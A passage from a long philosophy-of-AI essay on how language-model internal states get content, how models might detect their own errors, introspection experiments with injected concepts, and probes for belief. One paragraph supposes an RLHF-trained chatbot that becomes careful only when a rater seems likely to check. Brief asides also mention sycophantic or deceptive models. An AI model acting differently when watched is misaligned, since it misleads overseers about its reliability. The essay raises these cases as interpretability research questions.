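In a language model's initial training, or pre-training, y depends on which token came next in the text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard the news. A language model that continues "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would still correctly predict what people write, but the completed sentence would be false as a statement about Poland.

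Many developers then train the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank its answers, the developers train a second network to predict these rankings, and they adjust the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions. They argue that RLHF can give a model the ultimate function of producing true statements, because people rank answers partly by whether they are true. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams similarly concludes that "Warsaw" could be a success for a model that has only been pre-trained and an error for one that has also had RLHF.

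But raters can reward only answers they believe. If they judge 950 of 1,000 answers correctly, the reward matches what they believe every time but matches the truth only 95% of the time. This is the horse problem again. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that raters mostly approve of true answers because those answers are true, just as frogs mostly benefit from snapping because the small dark things are flies. That is reasonable if the raters check the facts, but much less so if they go by what sounds right. A program that tests a model's code provides a standard more independent of raters' beliefs.

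### Functions from deployment

Williams has since proposed a different standard in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk on the programme of the ESPP (2026) conference. A thing's etiological functions come from its causal history. Williams would replace them with "deployment functions", which depend on what people design, deploy or use a system to do. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict tokens. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function.

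Components can have functions even if designers and users don't know what they do. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of opaque networks lack functions based on intentions, because engineers have no beliefs about how those parts work. Williams replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The minerals had the function of forming plates because the plates contributed to that purpose.

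Williams argues that deployment functions fit the aims of interpretability better than training history does. Either can be used to tell when a component has failed, but researchers usually want to know why a model fails at what people now use it for, not whether it still does what training rewarded. Deployment functions would also remove one of Williams's reservations about the experiment by Chen and colleagues, who judged models trained only on text by their knowledge of real geography. That standard is right if people use those models to answer questions about geography.

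The two accounts disagree when people use a network for something other than its original task. Suppose developers trained the horse network on daytime photographs to distinguish horses from other animals, and a road authority now uses it to warn drivers of any large animal ahead. At night a cow activates the state, and a warning sign lights up. The state misrepresented the cow as a horse on the training account, but on the deployment account it correctly indicated a large animal, and its error rate on the 1,000 activations is zero instead of 5%. By day, a cow leaves the state inactive, which is correct on the training account but a missed detection on the deployment account.

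The deployment verdict is clearly more useful to the road authority, but it doesn't explain why the network detects cows only at night. The training account does, because a horse detector can mistake cows for horses in poor light, whereas a detector of large animals should also respond to cows in daylight. The training account also predicts that the state will respond to a donkey at dusk but not to a pig in full sunlight. An engineer could accept this account and add that the state's mistakes are useful to drivers, as an animal's false alarms about predators can be useful to the animal.

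If a racecourse used the same network to count horses, the same activation for the same photograph would be an error there and correct on the road. Williams could accept this, since the same stone can be a doorstop in one house and a paperweight in another. But the state's content would then depend partly on what its users want, which would make that content at least partly derived, in Searle's sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière were looking for content that doesn't depend on interpreters.

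An account based on deployment functions also has trouble with states that work against the user. Suppose RLHF has given a chatbot a state that becomes active when a rater seems likely to check the answer, and that makes the chatbot more careful. Training kept the state because it indicated a check and so raised the reward. The state may not help with the job people use the chatbot for, and may even do harm by allowing careless answers when a check seems unlikely. If so, it has no deployment function and therefore no content on this account, even though safety researchers would want to find and describe it. Appealing to training history would give the state a function, which seems a good reason to keep that approach.

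### The octopus

Whichever account we choose, a model that handles only text may seem unable to represent anything else. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued for this view in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus taps the undersea cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. Its replies may seem sensible, but it has never seen a coconut and cannot connect the signal for "coconut" with one.

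Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and they assume the octopus would too. So the question is whether the octopus's internal states are about coconuts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. They point out that "grounding" can mean linking a state for "dog" to images and movements, to other words, to facts in a database, or to an understanding that two speakers share. None of these links is enough, because each connects one representation to another and leaves open what makes any of them about dogs. The octopus needs referential grounding, the relation between a representation and the thing it is about.

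They answer that a model can have an indirect causal link to things in the world. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because others have told them about it, and a model's training text adds one more step to this chain of testimony. The model also needs a standard of correctness that involves the world, which they argue RLHF can provide. They suggest more tentatively that examples in a prompt can set such a standard while the model is working on that prompt.

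The first part is weaker than it looks. Williams points out that people often use words for things that are absent, in the future or fictional. Children learn about Santa Claus and uranium through the same kind of testimony. A chain of testimony can pass on an existing reference, but a match between words and other words doesn't show which chains lead to something real.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude from the second part that adding images or a robot body is not enough for referential grounding. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, but they think nothing in that training sets a standard that involves the world. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps that a robot carries out, but nobody trains the language model on whether the robot succeeds. Coelho Mollo and Millière seem right about SayCan but too strict about CLIP, because people mostly write captions that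 are true of the pictures, much as raters mostly approve of answers that are true.

Williams offers another argument, which doesn't depend on RLHF. Even if a model's only task is to predict text, a structure that corresponds to the world might help it do so. For example, to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, a model might start from the real relations between countries and capitals and then alter them. Similarly, if the octopus had an internal layout of an island, it could use it to predict what an islander would write after walking from the beach to the spring. Success would still mean sending plausible messages, but the match between the layout and the island would help explain it. Only experiments like those Williams proposed for capital cities can show whether a model uses such a structure or relies on which words occur together.

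### The world or people's picture of it

Suppose both islanders are wrong about where the spring is. An octopus that learns from their messages will put the spring in the same wrong place, and this will help it predict what they write. One could say that the octopus misrepresents the island, or that it correctly represents the islanders' beliefs about it.

Coelho Mollo takes up this difficulty in *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), more cautiously than in the earlier work with Millière. Coelho Mollo finds it unclear whether training is the kind of learning or selection that can give states representational functions. Even if it is, one must show that training selected states because of how the world is, and not only because of how people represent it. Otherwise AI systems would represent only how certain groups of people represent things. Coelho Mollo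 thinks that existing theories of content might work with some changes, but that it is also worth trying to develop new ones for neural networks.

Cojocariu goes further and argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that had to feed and flee, and that it loses its explanatory force when selection is for adequate language. The difference is real, because a frog that keeps snapping at pellets will go hungry, while a language model that repeats a common mistake may have a lower loss than one that corrects it. But this objection applies mainly to pre-training. It is weaker when a model is trained on whether its code runs or its moves are legal, because training then penalizes a mistake however common it is among people.

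A student who learns geography from an outdated atlas has false beliefs about the world rather than true beliefs about the atlas. One reason is that the student can check the atlas against the world, and would then treat the atlas as mistaken. We have less reason to say the same of a model that can only predict more text like its training text. A state in such a model could plausibly represent what people write about Poland rather than Poland itself, even if the state also matches the facts about Poland.

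### How much the remaining indeterminacy matters

According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to teleosemantics is that it cannot assign determinate functions, and therefore cannot assign determinate contents. For AI systems, people also disagree about where the functions come from. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish research programme, reports no consensus on how to identify the content of AI systems' representations, and raises the question of what role the intentions of designers and users should play.

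Researchers can remove some of this indeterminacy by checking whether the training set contained cows at night and how people labelled them, and by testing whether a state responds to the animal or only to its outline. They can also say which standard they are using, as in "relative to its training, this state misrepresents cows at night as horses". Some indeterminacy remains where neither a network's training nor its use distinguishes between possible contents. An experiment can show how the network responds in cases where those contents differ, but not which response would be correct.

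An interpreter who only wants to predict when the state will be active can describe it as "horse or cow at night" without deciding whether the response to cows is a fault. But someone who wants to repair the network has to know whether it is, and can't tell from that description.

How much this matters depends on how often the candidates differ on the inputs the network will receive. "Horse" and "horse or cow at night" differ on 5% of the activations in the example, but on none if the camera is in a stable that never houses cows. "True" and "the raters believe it" also differed on 5% of the answers. If a company wants to use a model's internal states to catch errors that its own experts miss, it most needs to know what the states represent for that 5%.

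## Checking whether the network can register its own errors

Training labels, raters and users can each provide a standard by which an internal state is wrong, but none of them gives the network a way to detect the error. When a cow at night activates the horse network's state, the network outputs the label "horse", and only someone who can see the cow knows that the label is wrong. On one view, a state whose errors the network can't detect represents nothing for the network itself. Whether a network can detect its errors also matters to people who reject that view, because a network that does so might correct them or warn its users.

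### Error for an observer and error for the system

Most theories of representation try to explain how a state can be wrong. Bickhard's *Interaction and Representation* sets a stricter test by requiring that the system be able, at least potentially, to detect that its own state is wrong. A representation must be able to be true or false for whatever it is a representation for. If only an outside observer can tell that a state is wrong, it is a representation for the observer and not for the system, much like ink on a map.

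Bickhard thinks the leading theories of content fail this test, including Fodor's answer to the disjunction problem. Suppose cows activate a state, and so do horses on dark nights. On Fodor's account, the state represents cows if horses would not activate it unless cows did, while cows would activate it even if horses never did. Applying this rule requires knowing which animal is there and what would have happened in other circumstances, and the system has no access to either. Bickhard adds that the rule also fits cases where nothing is represented. A poison can trigger a cell's receptor only because it mimics the molecule that normally does so, and that molecule would trigger the receptor even if the poison never did, but the cell represents neither.

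In Bickhard's view, appealing to functions doesn't explain how a system could detect its own errors either. A frog can't consult the evolutionary history of its fly detector to learn that it shouldn't snap at a pebble. It also can't compare the detector's signal with what is there, because it has access to that only through its own states.

Bickhard's solution is for a system to detect its errors through the results of its actions. A frog that sees a fly can flick its tongue, but if it also sees a hawk's shadow, it can jump into the water instead. To select an action, it needs internal indications of which actions are available and which internal state each should lead to. Because the expected outcome is a state of the frog, such as the one that normally follows a meal, the frog can register whether that state arrives without representing anything outside itself. If it doesn't arrive, something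 the action presupposed about the world was false.

The first step of the argument is the doubtful one. Someone who dies believing a lie had a false belief, even though they never found out. Bickhard can reply that they could have found out, but this depends on what "could" covers. The horse network could detect cows too, if an engineer added the right parts. The requirement rules anything out only if it is limited to mechanisms the system already has, and then it seems too strict as a condition on content. It is much more convincing as a condition on learning and self-correction because, as Bickhard points out, an error can't guide what a system does next if the system can't detect it.

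### Failed actions as signs of error

Gładziejewski takes four conditions for representation from road maps: similarity, action guidance, decouplability and error detection. People with an outdated map can seldom compare it with the terrain from the air, but they can notice that they keep ending up in the wrong place. This doesn't tell them what went wrong, because someone in Brooklyn who thinks they are in Upper Manhattan will get lost even with a perfect map of New York.

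Gładziejewski applies the condition to predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals from an internal model of their causes. If someone mistakes a tiger for a plush toy and tries to hug it, the signals that follow will differ sharply from the predicted ones. Once the difference, weighted by how reliable the signals seem, passes a threshold, the brain looks for a better hypothesis. It can revise its current guess or change the model itself. The brain may also miscalculate the difference, but the condition requires only a signal that tends to accompany misrepresentation and leads to revision.

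A language model in ordinary use can give up a guess in the middle of an answer, but its weights stay fixed, so changing what it has learned requires further training.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, use Bickhard's test to determine what a state represents. In their view, a state represents snakes and not ropes because the system can later recognise its mistake when a rope causes that state. They conclude that an ordinary feed-forward network, in which signals travel only from input to output, has no representations in this sense. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as "old", it has responded correctly to the wrinkles and, from its own perspective, has made no mistake.

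One proposal is to add error units, as in a small simulated circuit that tells salt from sugar. The unit for salt becomes active when the visual input is white. If taste input then arrives and the unit for "salty" stays inactive, an error unit becomes active and inhibits the unit for salt. Another kind of error unit responds to things that should be absent, such as an unexpected taste. This takes only a few dozen connections, so training could plausibly produce something similar in a large network. But it also suggests that error detection alone is a rather weak test of whether a network's states are representations.

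### Animals that don't check, and comparing channels

One objection is that many animals seem to represent things without checking for errors. A frog may keep snapping at dummies, yet it seems odd to say that its visual system represents nothing. Bickhard treats the test as a requirement, so he has to reject such cases, while Gładziejewski can accept them because the map conditions are meant to be sufficient for representation, not necessary.

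Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, accept that a frog's bug detectors may not represent anything, because amphibians don't seem to register a conflict between the detectors' signal and the signal from the tongue when they swallow a dummy. If frogs do register it, Mamak and Miłkowski say, the errors frogs can detect should limit what we take the detectors to represent. This would help us choose between "food" and "small dark moving thing". A frog that spat out dummy pellets and afterwards ignored them would be treating its first response as a mistake, which favours "food".

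Their own requirement is weaker than Bickhard's, because it doesn't need a failed action. A system only has to compare information from different channels and detect inconsistencies. For example, software that reads typed pages can use both the shape of a mark and the word around it. If the shape suggests the digit 1 but the word is "c_ock", the software has evidence of an error without access to what the typist meant.

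Disagreement reveals only that at least one channel is wrong, and how many errors it reveals depends on whether the channels go wrong together. Suppose that two channels answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time:

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels wrong | 1% | 8% |
| Only the first wrong | 9% | 2% |
| Only the second wrong | 9% | 2% |
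| Share of the first channel's errors revealed | 90% | 20% |

A language model that checks an answer by producing a second one uses the same weights both times. If its training text repeated a false claim, both answers will probably repeat it.

### Where an error signal could arise in a language model

During a forward pass (one run through a model's layers), signals don't flow back to earlier layers, but a later layer can compare two earlier states and override one of them. A researcher could test this directly in Othello-GPT by giving one square a false value in a single layer's representation of the board, then checking whether later layers restore the true value from the list of moves. That would be a correction, but the later layers might have made it simply by computing the board again, without registering the error. To show that the network registers the error, the researcher would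 need to find a state that becomes active when the represented board conflicts with the moves, whichever square is wrong.

A model has more opportunities to register its own errors over many tokens than over one, because each token it writes becomes part of its input and attention heads can also draw on activations from earlier positions. A model can therefore detect that the fourth line of its calculation contradicts the second, even if no layer registered a problem when the model wrote either line.

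Feedback from tools and environments comes closest to Bickhard's failed actions. If a model writes a program expecting it to print 12 and it prints 15, the action has failed. This check is more independent than having the model reread its own output, because the result doesn't come from the model's weights. But the result reaches the model as more text, and later layers still have to process it as evidence against something the model represented earlier.

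In training, every wrong prediction produces an exact measure of error, but the network doesn't receive it. Suppose that a training text says "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the network gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 and "Canberra" 0.1. The loss is −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits. The training program computes this number outside the network, uses it to adjust the weights and discards it. After training, nobody computes it, because a user's question doesn't come with the right answer. The model still has its own probabilities, which determine the loss it should expect on average if they are accurate:

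H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here that is only 0.47 bits. The other 2.85 bits reflect how wrong the model was, and they can't be determined from its probabilities. Bickhard's point about the frog also applies to the model. If a state's function comes from training, the trained model can't use that history to check whether the state is performing that function.

A partial exception occurs when a model reads someone else's text. The token it had to predict arrives as the next input, so later layers could compare it with the prediction. When the model writes, it chooses the next token itself, so a confident false answer produces very little surprise. If it writes "Sydney", for example, the surprise is just 0.15 bits. A model that registers such errors must do so in some other way.

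### Internal signals that predict mistakes

Training may still give a model states that indicate when it is likely to be wrong, if such states help it produce better answers. In 2025, Anqi Zhang and colleagues looked for them in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. They trained probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether an intermediate answer was correct. The probes predicted this well, sometimes before the model had finished writing the answer. When the researchers used a probe to determine when the model should stop, it produced 24% fewer tokens without becoming less accurate.

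The saving suggests the models weren't making full use of the information, since they kept working after reaching answers the probes could classify as correct. But the probes might have detected easy questions rather than correct answers. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would control for this. Even then, only an intervention could show whether the models use the signal to correct their mistakes.

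Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied something closer to Mamak and Miłkowski's comparison of channels. For example, they told models that, according to an encyclopedia, the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital. The prompt and the model's own knowledge supported different answers.

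To measure each answer's strength inside the model, the researchers copied hidden states into a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of x, and checked whether the model's text mentioned Paris or New York. An answer's score is the share of layers and positions from which they could recover it. In Gemma-3 27B, the true answer's score minus the false answer's had a median of 0.45 without a false claim. The median fell to −0.22 when the claim came from an anonymous Reddit post and to −0.40 when it came from an encyclopedia. Strengthening one answer inside the model steered the final answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

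The researchers also showed models examples labelled with these scores and asked them to predict the score in new cases. The models often did this well above chance, and their predictions changed when the researchers strengthened one of the answers. Instructions about how to resolve conflicts also had more effect when the internal conflict was greater. This is evidence that the models' behaviour depends on the conflict itself, but a model can be wrong without any internal conflict, as it would be if the encyclopedia's claim completely displaced "Paris".

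### Familiar names and invented answers

A signal that affects behaviour can also cause mistakes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. One group of features is active by default and promotes a reply that the model can't answer. A second group, active for familiar names, suppresses the first. The model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to name a sport for "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the second group for Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

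Changing this signal turns a refusal into an invented answer, so the model does use it. But the signal tracks whether a name is familiar, not whether the model can answer the question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that other people wrote. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, though the model apparently couldn't recall a paper he had written.

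Whether the features were wrong in that case depends on what they represent. If they represent "this name is familiar", they were right about Karpathy, and the error comes from how later features use them. If they represent "I can answer this", they were wrong. Their effect on refusals favours the second reading. In either case, the circuit acts before the model answers and doesn't check whether the name of the paper fits the person, so it can prevent an error but doesn't register one.

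### Backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models often stop after a step, write something like "Wait" and try another approach. This backtracking looks like error detection followed by correction. In 2025, Jake Ward and colleagues studied it in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. They used the original Llama's activations to find a direction associated with backtracking. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack, but adding it to the original model's did not. The training therefore seems to have given an existing direction a new use.

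Here the evidence that the model uses a direction is better than the evidence that the direction carries information about error, the reverse of the case with Zhang's probes. A direction that makes a model write "Wait" might represent that the last step was wrong, but it might also represent uncertainty or just trigger a habit that training rewarded.

A better test would combine the two approaches. The researcher would collect correct and incorrect steps of similar difficulty, check whether activation along the direction is higher after the incorrect ones, and then reduce that activation after the incorrect steps only. If the model stopped correcting its mistakes but otherwise reasoned as before, the direction would be a good candidate for an error signal that the model uses. Counting how often a model writes "Wait" can't replace this test, because models can backtrack from correct steps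 too.

### Lindsey's injected concepts

Introspection is the hardest case because a model trained on many people's reports of their own thoughts can describe its internal states fluently without consulting them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore sets four criteria for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That dependence must run through the model's internal activity, not through text it has already written. The model must also have registered a fact about the state before or while reporting it.

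The last criterion excludes correct answers that don't require the model to recognize the stimulation. If someone stimulates the neurons that promote the word "love" and asks a model what it is thinking about, it may write "I am thinking about love" because the stimulation has made that word more likely. Lindsey instead asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, so that the injected concept couldn't by itself produce the answer "yes".

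To inject a concept, Lindsey computed a vector for it by subtraction, much as Noël did, and added that vector to the activations during the conversation. After an injection based on text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the best models in the study, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at a suitable layer and strength. They often reported the injection at the start of the answer, before they could have inferred it from their own text.

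Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to error detection. Lindsey placed an unsuitable word, such as "bread", in the model's previous answer and then asked the model about it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. The model's judgement therefore depended on its earlier internal states and not just on how odd the word looked.

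The model compared its text with its earlier activations and acted on a mismatch. But it checked only whether the word fitted what it had been about to write, so a false statement that it had been about to make would pass. The check is also easy to fool, since changing the earlier activations made the model treat someone else's word as its own.

### Noticing a change without its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. These are the results from coherent answers, averaged over injection strengths:

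| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False reports without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should tend to resemble it. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while right ones came later, after as many as 43 words for one layer. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then guess what it was,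 and that they guess correctly mainly because the injection makes the concept's name more likely to appear in their text.

Their controls also suggest that not every "yes" is reliable. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where it did well, it said in 29% of cases that it felt as though it had hands. It reported its own injection more often than that, so a general tendency to agree with strange questions doesn't explain all of those reports.

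In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced part of how Gemma3-27B detects an injection. Some features in the layers after the injection respond to changes in many different directions. They suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise promote the answer "No". This resembles the known-name circuit, in which evidence also suppresses a default reply. Naming the injected concept relies on largely different mechanisms in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detecting an injection from identifying its content.

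Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported injections in about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one, so its reports did not distinguish the two. In another model, OLMo, the ability to detect injections first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald found that when their models denied an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than when there was no injection. A model's "No" is therefore weak evidence that it has no internal signal of an injection.

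A commenter on the online essay *skepticism about introspection in llms* suggests avoiding yes-or-no questions, which removes the bias towards "yes". The commenter injects a concept into one of five sentences, asks the model which sentence it was, and reports that larger models do better. But an injection is an unusual disturbance, and most of a model's mistakes presumably come from its normal processing. A model that detects every injection might still fail to register an ordinary error, such as confidently naming the wrong capital.

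### Higher-order representations

A higher-order representation is a representation of another representation. In Othello-GPT, a first-order state might represent D3 as black, and a higher-order state might represent that first-order state as unreliable. The first-order state is correct if D3 is black, whereas the higher-order state is correct if the first-order state is unreliable, whatever is on D3.

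According to Sprevak and Fallon, Patrick Butlin argues that there is prima facie but not conclusive evidence that language models have higher-order representations, which could explain how they describe and predict their own behaviour. The main difficulty is that every layer responds to the states of earlier layers. If responding to a state were enough to represent it, almost every state in a deep network would be a higher-order representation.

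Harding's criteria offer a stricter test. The features Macar and colleagues found carry information about whether an injection took place, and the model uses that information, since suppressing the gates changes its answer. The false reports that appeared after the researchers removed the refusal direction could be cases of misrepresentation. But the features' content is uncertain. It might be "someone has changed my state", or only "this activity doesn't fit the text". The second needn't be about a representation as such, and the "apple" guesses give no reason to attribute anything richer.

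Philosophers also disagree about how much introspection requires. *Missing the Subject*, by Zakharova, uses the term "lightweight account" for the view that a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that lets them guide its behaviour. Zakharova argues that this view leaves out what is essential to genuine introspection. A system can detect errors without introspecting even in the lightweight sense. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya's error units register a conflict between "salt" and a missing salty taste, and correct it, without representing either state as a state of the circuit.

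## Telling belief-like states from goal-like states

A belief and a goal can have the same content and differ only in direction of fit, so a researcher can't tell which one a state works like just from knowing what it is about.

### One content, several attitudes

In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, so someone who read both might not be able to tell which was which. But if both say "butter" and the man has bought margarine, the detective's list is wrong and he can correct it, while the man's list is fine and he has to go back to the shop.

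A system can also entertain a proposition without believing it or wanting it to be true. Someone who reads a novel in which New York is the capital of France understands that idea in this way, and no one is mistaken just because it is false. Language models process a great deal of fiction, quotation and error, so a proposition that a researcher decodes from their activations may be one the model merely entertains. Chalmers's programme for interpretability therefore aims to recover the model's attitude to a proposition as well as the proposition itself.

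Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call a representation a belief if it guides the model's response, whether or not the model holds it true. They chose this definition because it is hard to separate what a model holds true from what is true. But their results suggest that this definition also covers states that are not beliefs. They told models that New York is the capital of France. In Gemma, the true answer's score minus the false answer's had a median of −0.35 when the prompt simply asserted the falsehood. The median rose to −0.01 when the prompt also told the model to trust its own knowledge, and fell to −0.49 when it told the model to treat the user as authoritative. Neither instruction contains evidence about France, and a model that was only playing along with the user could produce the same pattern.

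### Four requirements for belief

People often reveal their beliefs through their bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money, so they propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses when it generates text. They set four requirements for such a state.

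The first requirement is accuracy. A researcher tests it by decoding the state for sentences whose truth is settled and which the model ought to know. Someone interpreting an unknown language starts similarly, by assuming that its speakers are right about whether there are chairs in the room, rather than about monetary policy. Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model succeeds. A model trained on misleading text might have reasonable beliefs that are false, but reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. Because the test needs sentences whose truth is settled, it can't include "humans have free will" or most claims about economics, even though people would like to know what a model believes about them.

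Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. If the state gives each sentence a probability, then for any sentence S,

P(S) + P(not S) = 1

and "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" should get the same probability with its halves in either order. So should "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can run this test without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for even and odd should still add up to 1.

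Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. A researcher can check this by training a probe on sentences about cities and testing it on sentences about plants. The probe would fail if the model used the same line in activation space for both subjects but swapped the true and false ends. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this requirement is for the interpreter's benefit. A model that recorded truth differently for each subject would still be tracking truth, but nobody could read its beliefs about a new subject.

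The last requirement is use, which corresponds to Harding's criterion of the same name but is harder to test. Suppose a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If a researcher shifts its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it should choose the newspaper. This prediction assumes the model is trying to give good advice. A model trying to deceive would also do better with true beliefs, but it would act on them differently. Testing for belief therefore requires some assumption about goals.

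Accuracy and use are the requirements that mainly distinguish beliefs from other attitudes. A state that represented a model's goals would be accurate only when those goals happened to be met, and a proposition that the model entertained without believing shouldn't guide its choices about other things. Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four requirements as matters of degree, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. The better a state meets the requirements, the more useful it is to call it a belief. If no state meets them at all well, Herrmann and Levinstein think it wouldn't be very helpful to talk about a model's beliefs.

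### The first truth probes

The early attempts to read beliefs from activations each relied mainly on one of these requirements. In 2022, Burns and colleagues used a version of coherence. They looked for a property that behaves as truth should when a sentence is negated, without telling their probe which sentences were true. Many other properties can behave the same way, such as "true in some imaginary world" and "believed by most Westerners". The probe's scores for a sentence and its negation should add up to 1, but they do so whether they are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9, so this condition can't show which end of the direction is "true".

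In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell relied on accuracy. They trained probes on sentences labelled true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes did very well. But the sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added some to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. Guessing would score about 50%. The probes may have learned something like whether two names belong together. Because "Paris" and "France" do, such a probe would be right about the plain sentence but wrong about "Paris is not the capital of France".

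Marks and Tegmark responded to these failures with new datasets that included negated and compound sentences. They found directions by subtracting averages, as Noël later did. The direction for plain statements about cities seemed to differ from that for negated ones. One of their hypotheses was that models represent the truth of various kinds of statement without a single feature for truth. Probes also worked better at later layers for more complex sentences, which makes sense if a model has to evaluate A and B before it can evaluate "A and B". A decoder that accounted for this might restore some uniformity.

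Marks and Tegmark also tested whether models use the internal states that supposedly represent truth. They asked models to judge whether statements were true, and switched those states from true to false or the reverse. The models then tended to treat true statements as false and false ones as true. This is better evidence than decoding alone, but a direction that promotes the word "True" might pass the same test. There is no obvious reason such a direction would change a choice between an umbrella and a newspaper.

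### Belief stability in 2026

More recent work has done more to improve how probes detect truth in a model's internal states than to settle whether the model uses what they detect. Tiwari's group found that most of the features a truth probe weighs heavily had little effect on the model's answer. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use probes with three classes ("true", "false" and "neither") in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They interpret the third class as suspended judgement, which a two-class probe would have to label as belief or disbelief.

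Their main interest is how well a belief holds up alongside the model's others. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which would make the belief about Oslo more fragile. To measure this, they take every other statement x that the model doesn't disbelieve and define the stability of a belief P as

γ(P) = the share of statements x for which P(P | x) > t

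The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classifies as believed. A second probe, run on sentences of the form "Given x, P," estimates the conditional probability of P. If that probability stays above t for 90 out of 100 statements x, the stability of P is 0.9.

Across models, the median stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability accounted for only 39% to 47% of the variation in its stability, depending on the subject. The probabilities seldom satisfied the rules of probability exactly, but they needed only small adjustments to do so. Some of that coherence may come from the second probe, because its training labels already followed a consistent logic.

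For the strongest result, Dies and colleagues repeatedly challenged the models' answers in conversation and compared beliefs that had the same probability. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, so the stability measured with the probe is also related to how the models behave. It's less clear that a belief always moved, since a sycophantic model may change its answer without changing what it represents as true.

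### One belief and many decisions

If the same belief can lead to different actions when the stakes differ, an experimenter can vary the stakes and check whether the belief stays the same. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this with medical records, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify who has a hidden role) and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. They used 500 cases in each of these areas and asked a model 16 questions about each case. Some questions asked how likely something was, such as that a patient has kidney disease, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

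They then looked for a single number z, between 0 and 1, that would predict all the answers. In one version, the probability that the model acts is given by

logit P(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

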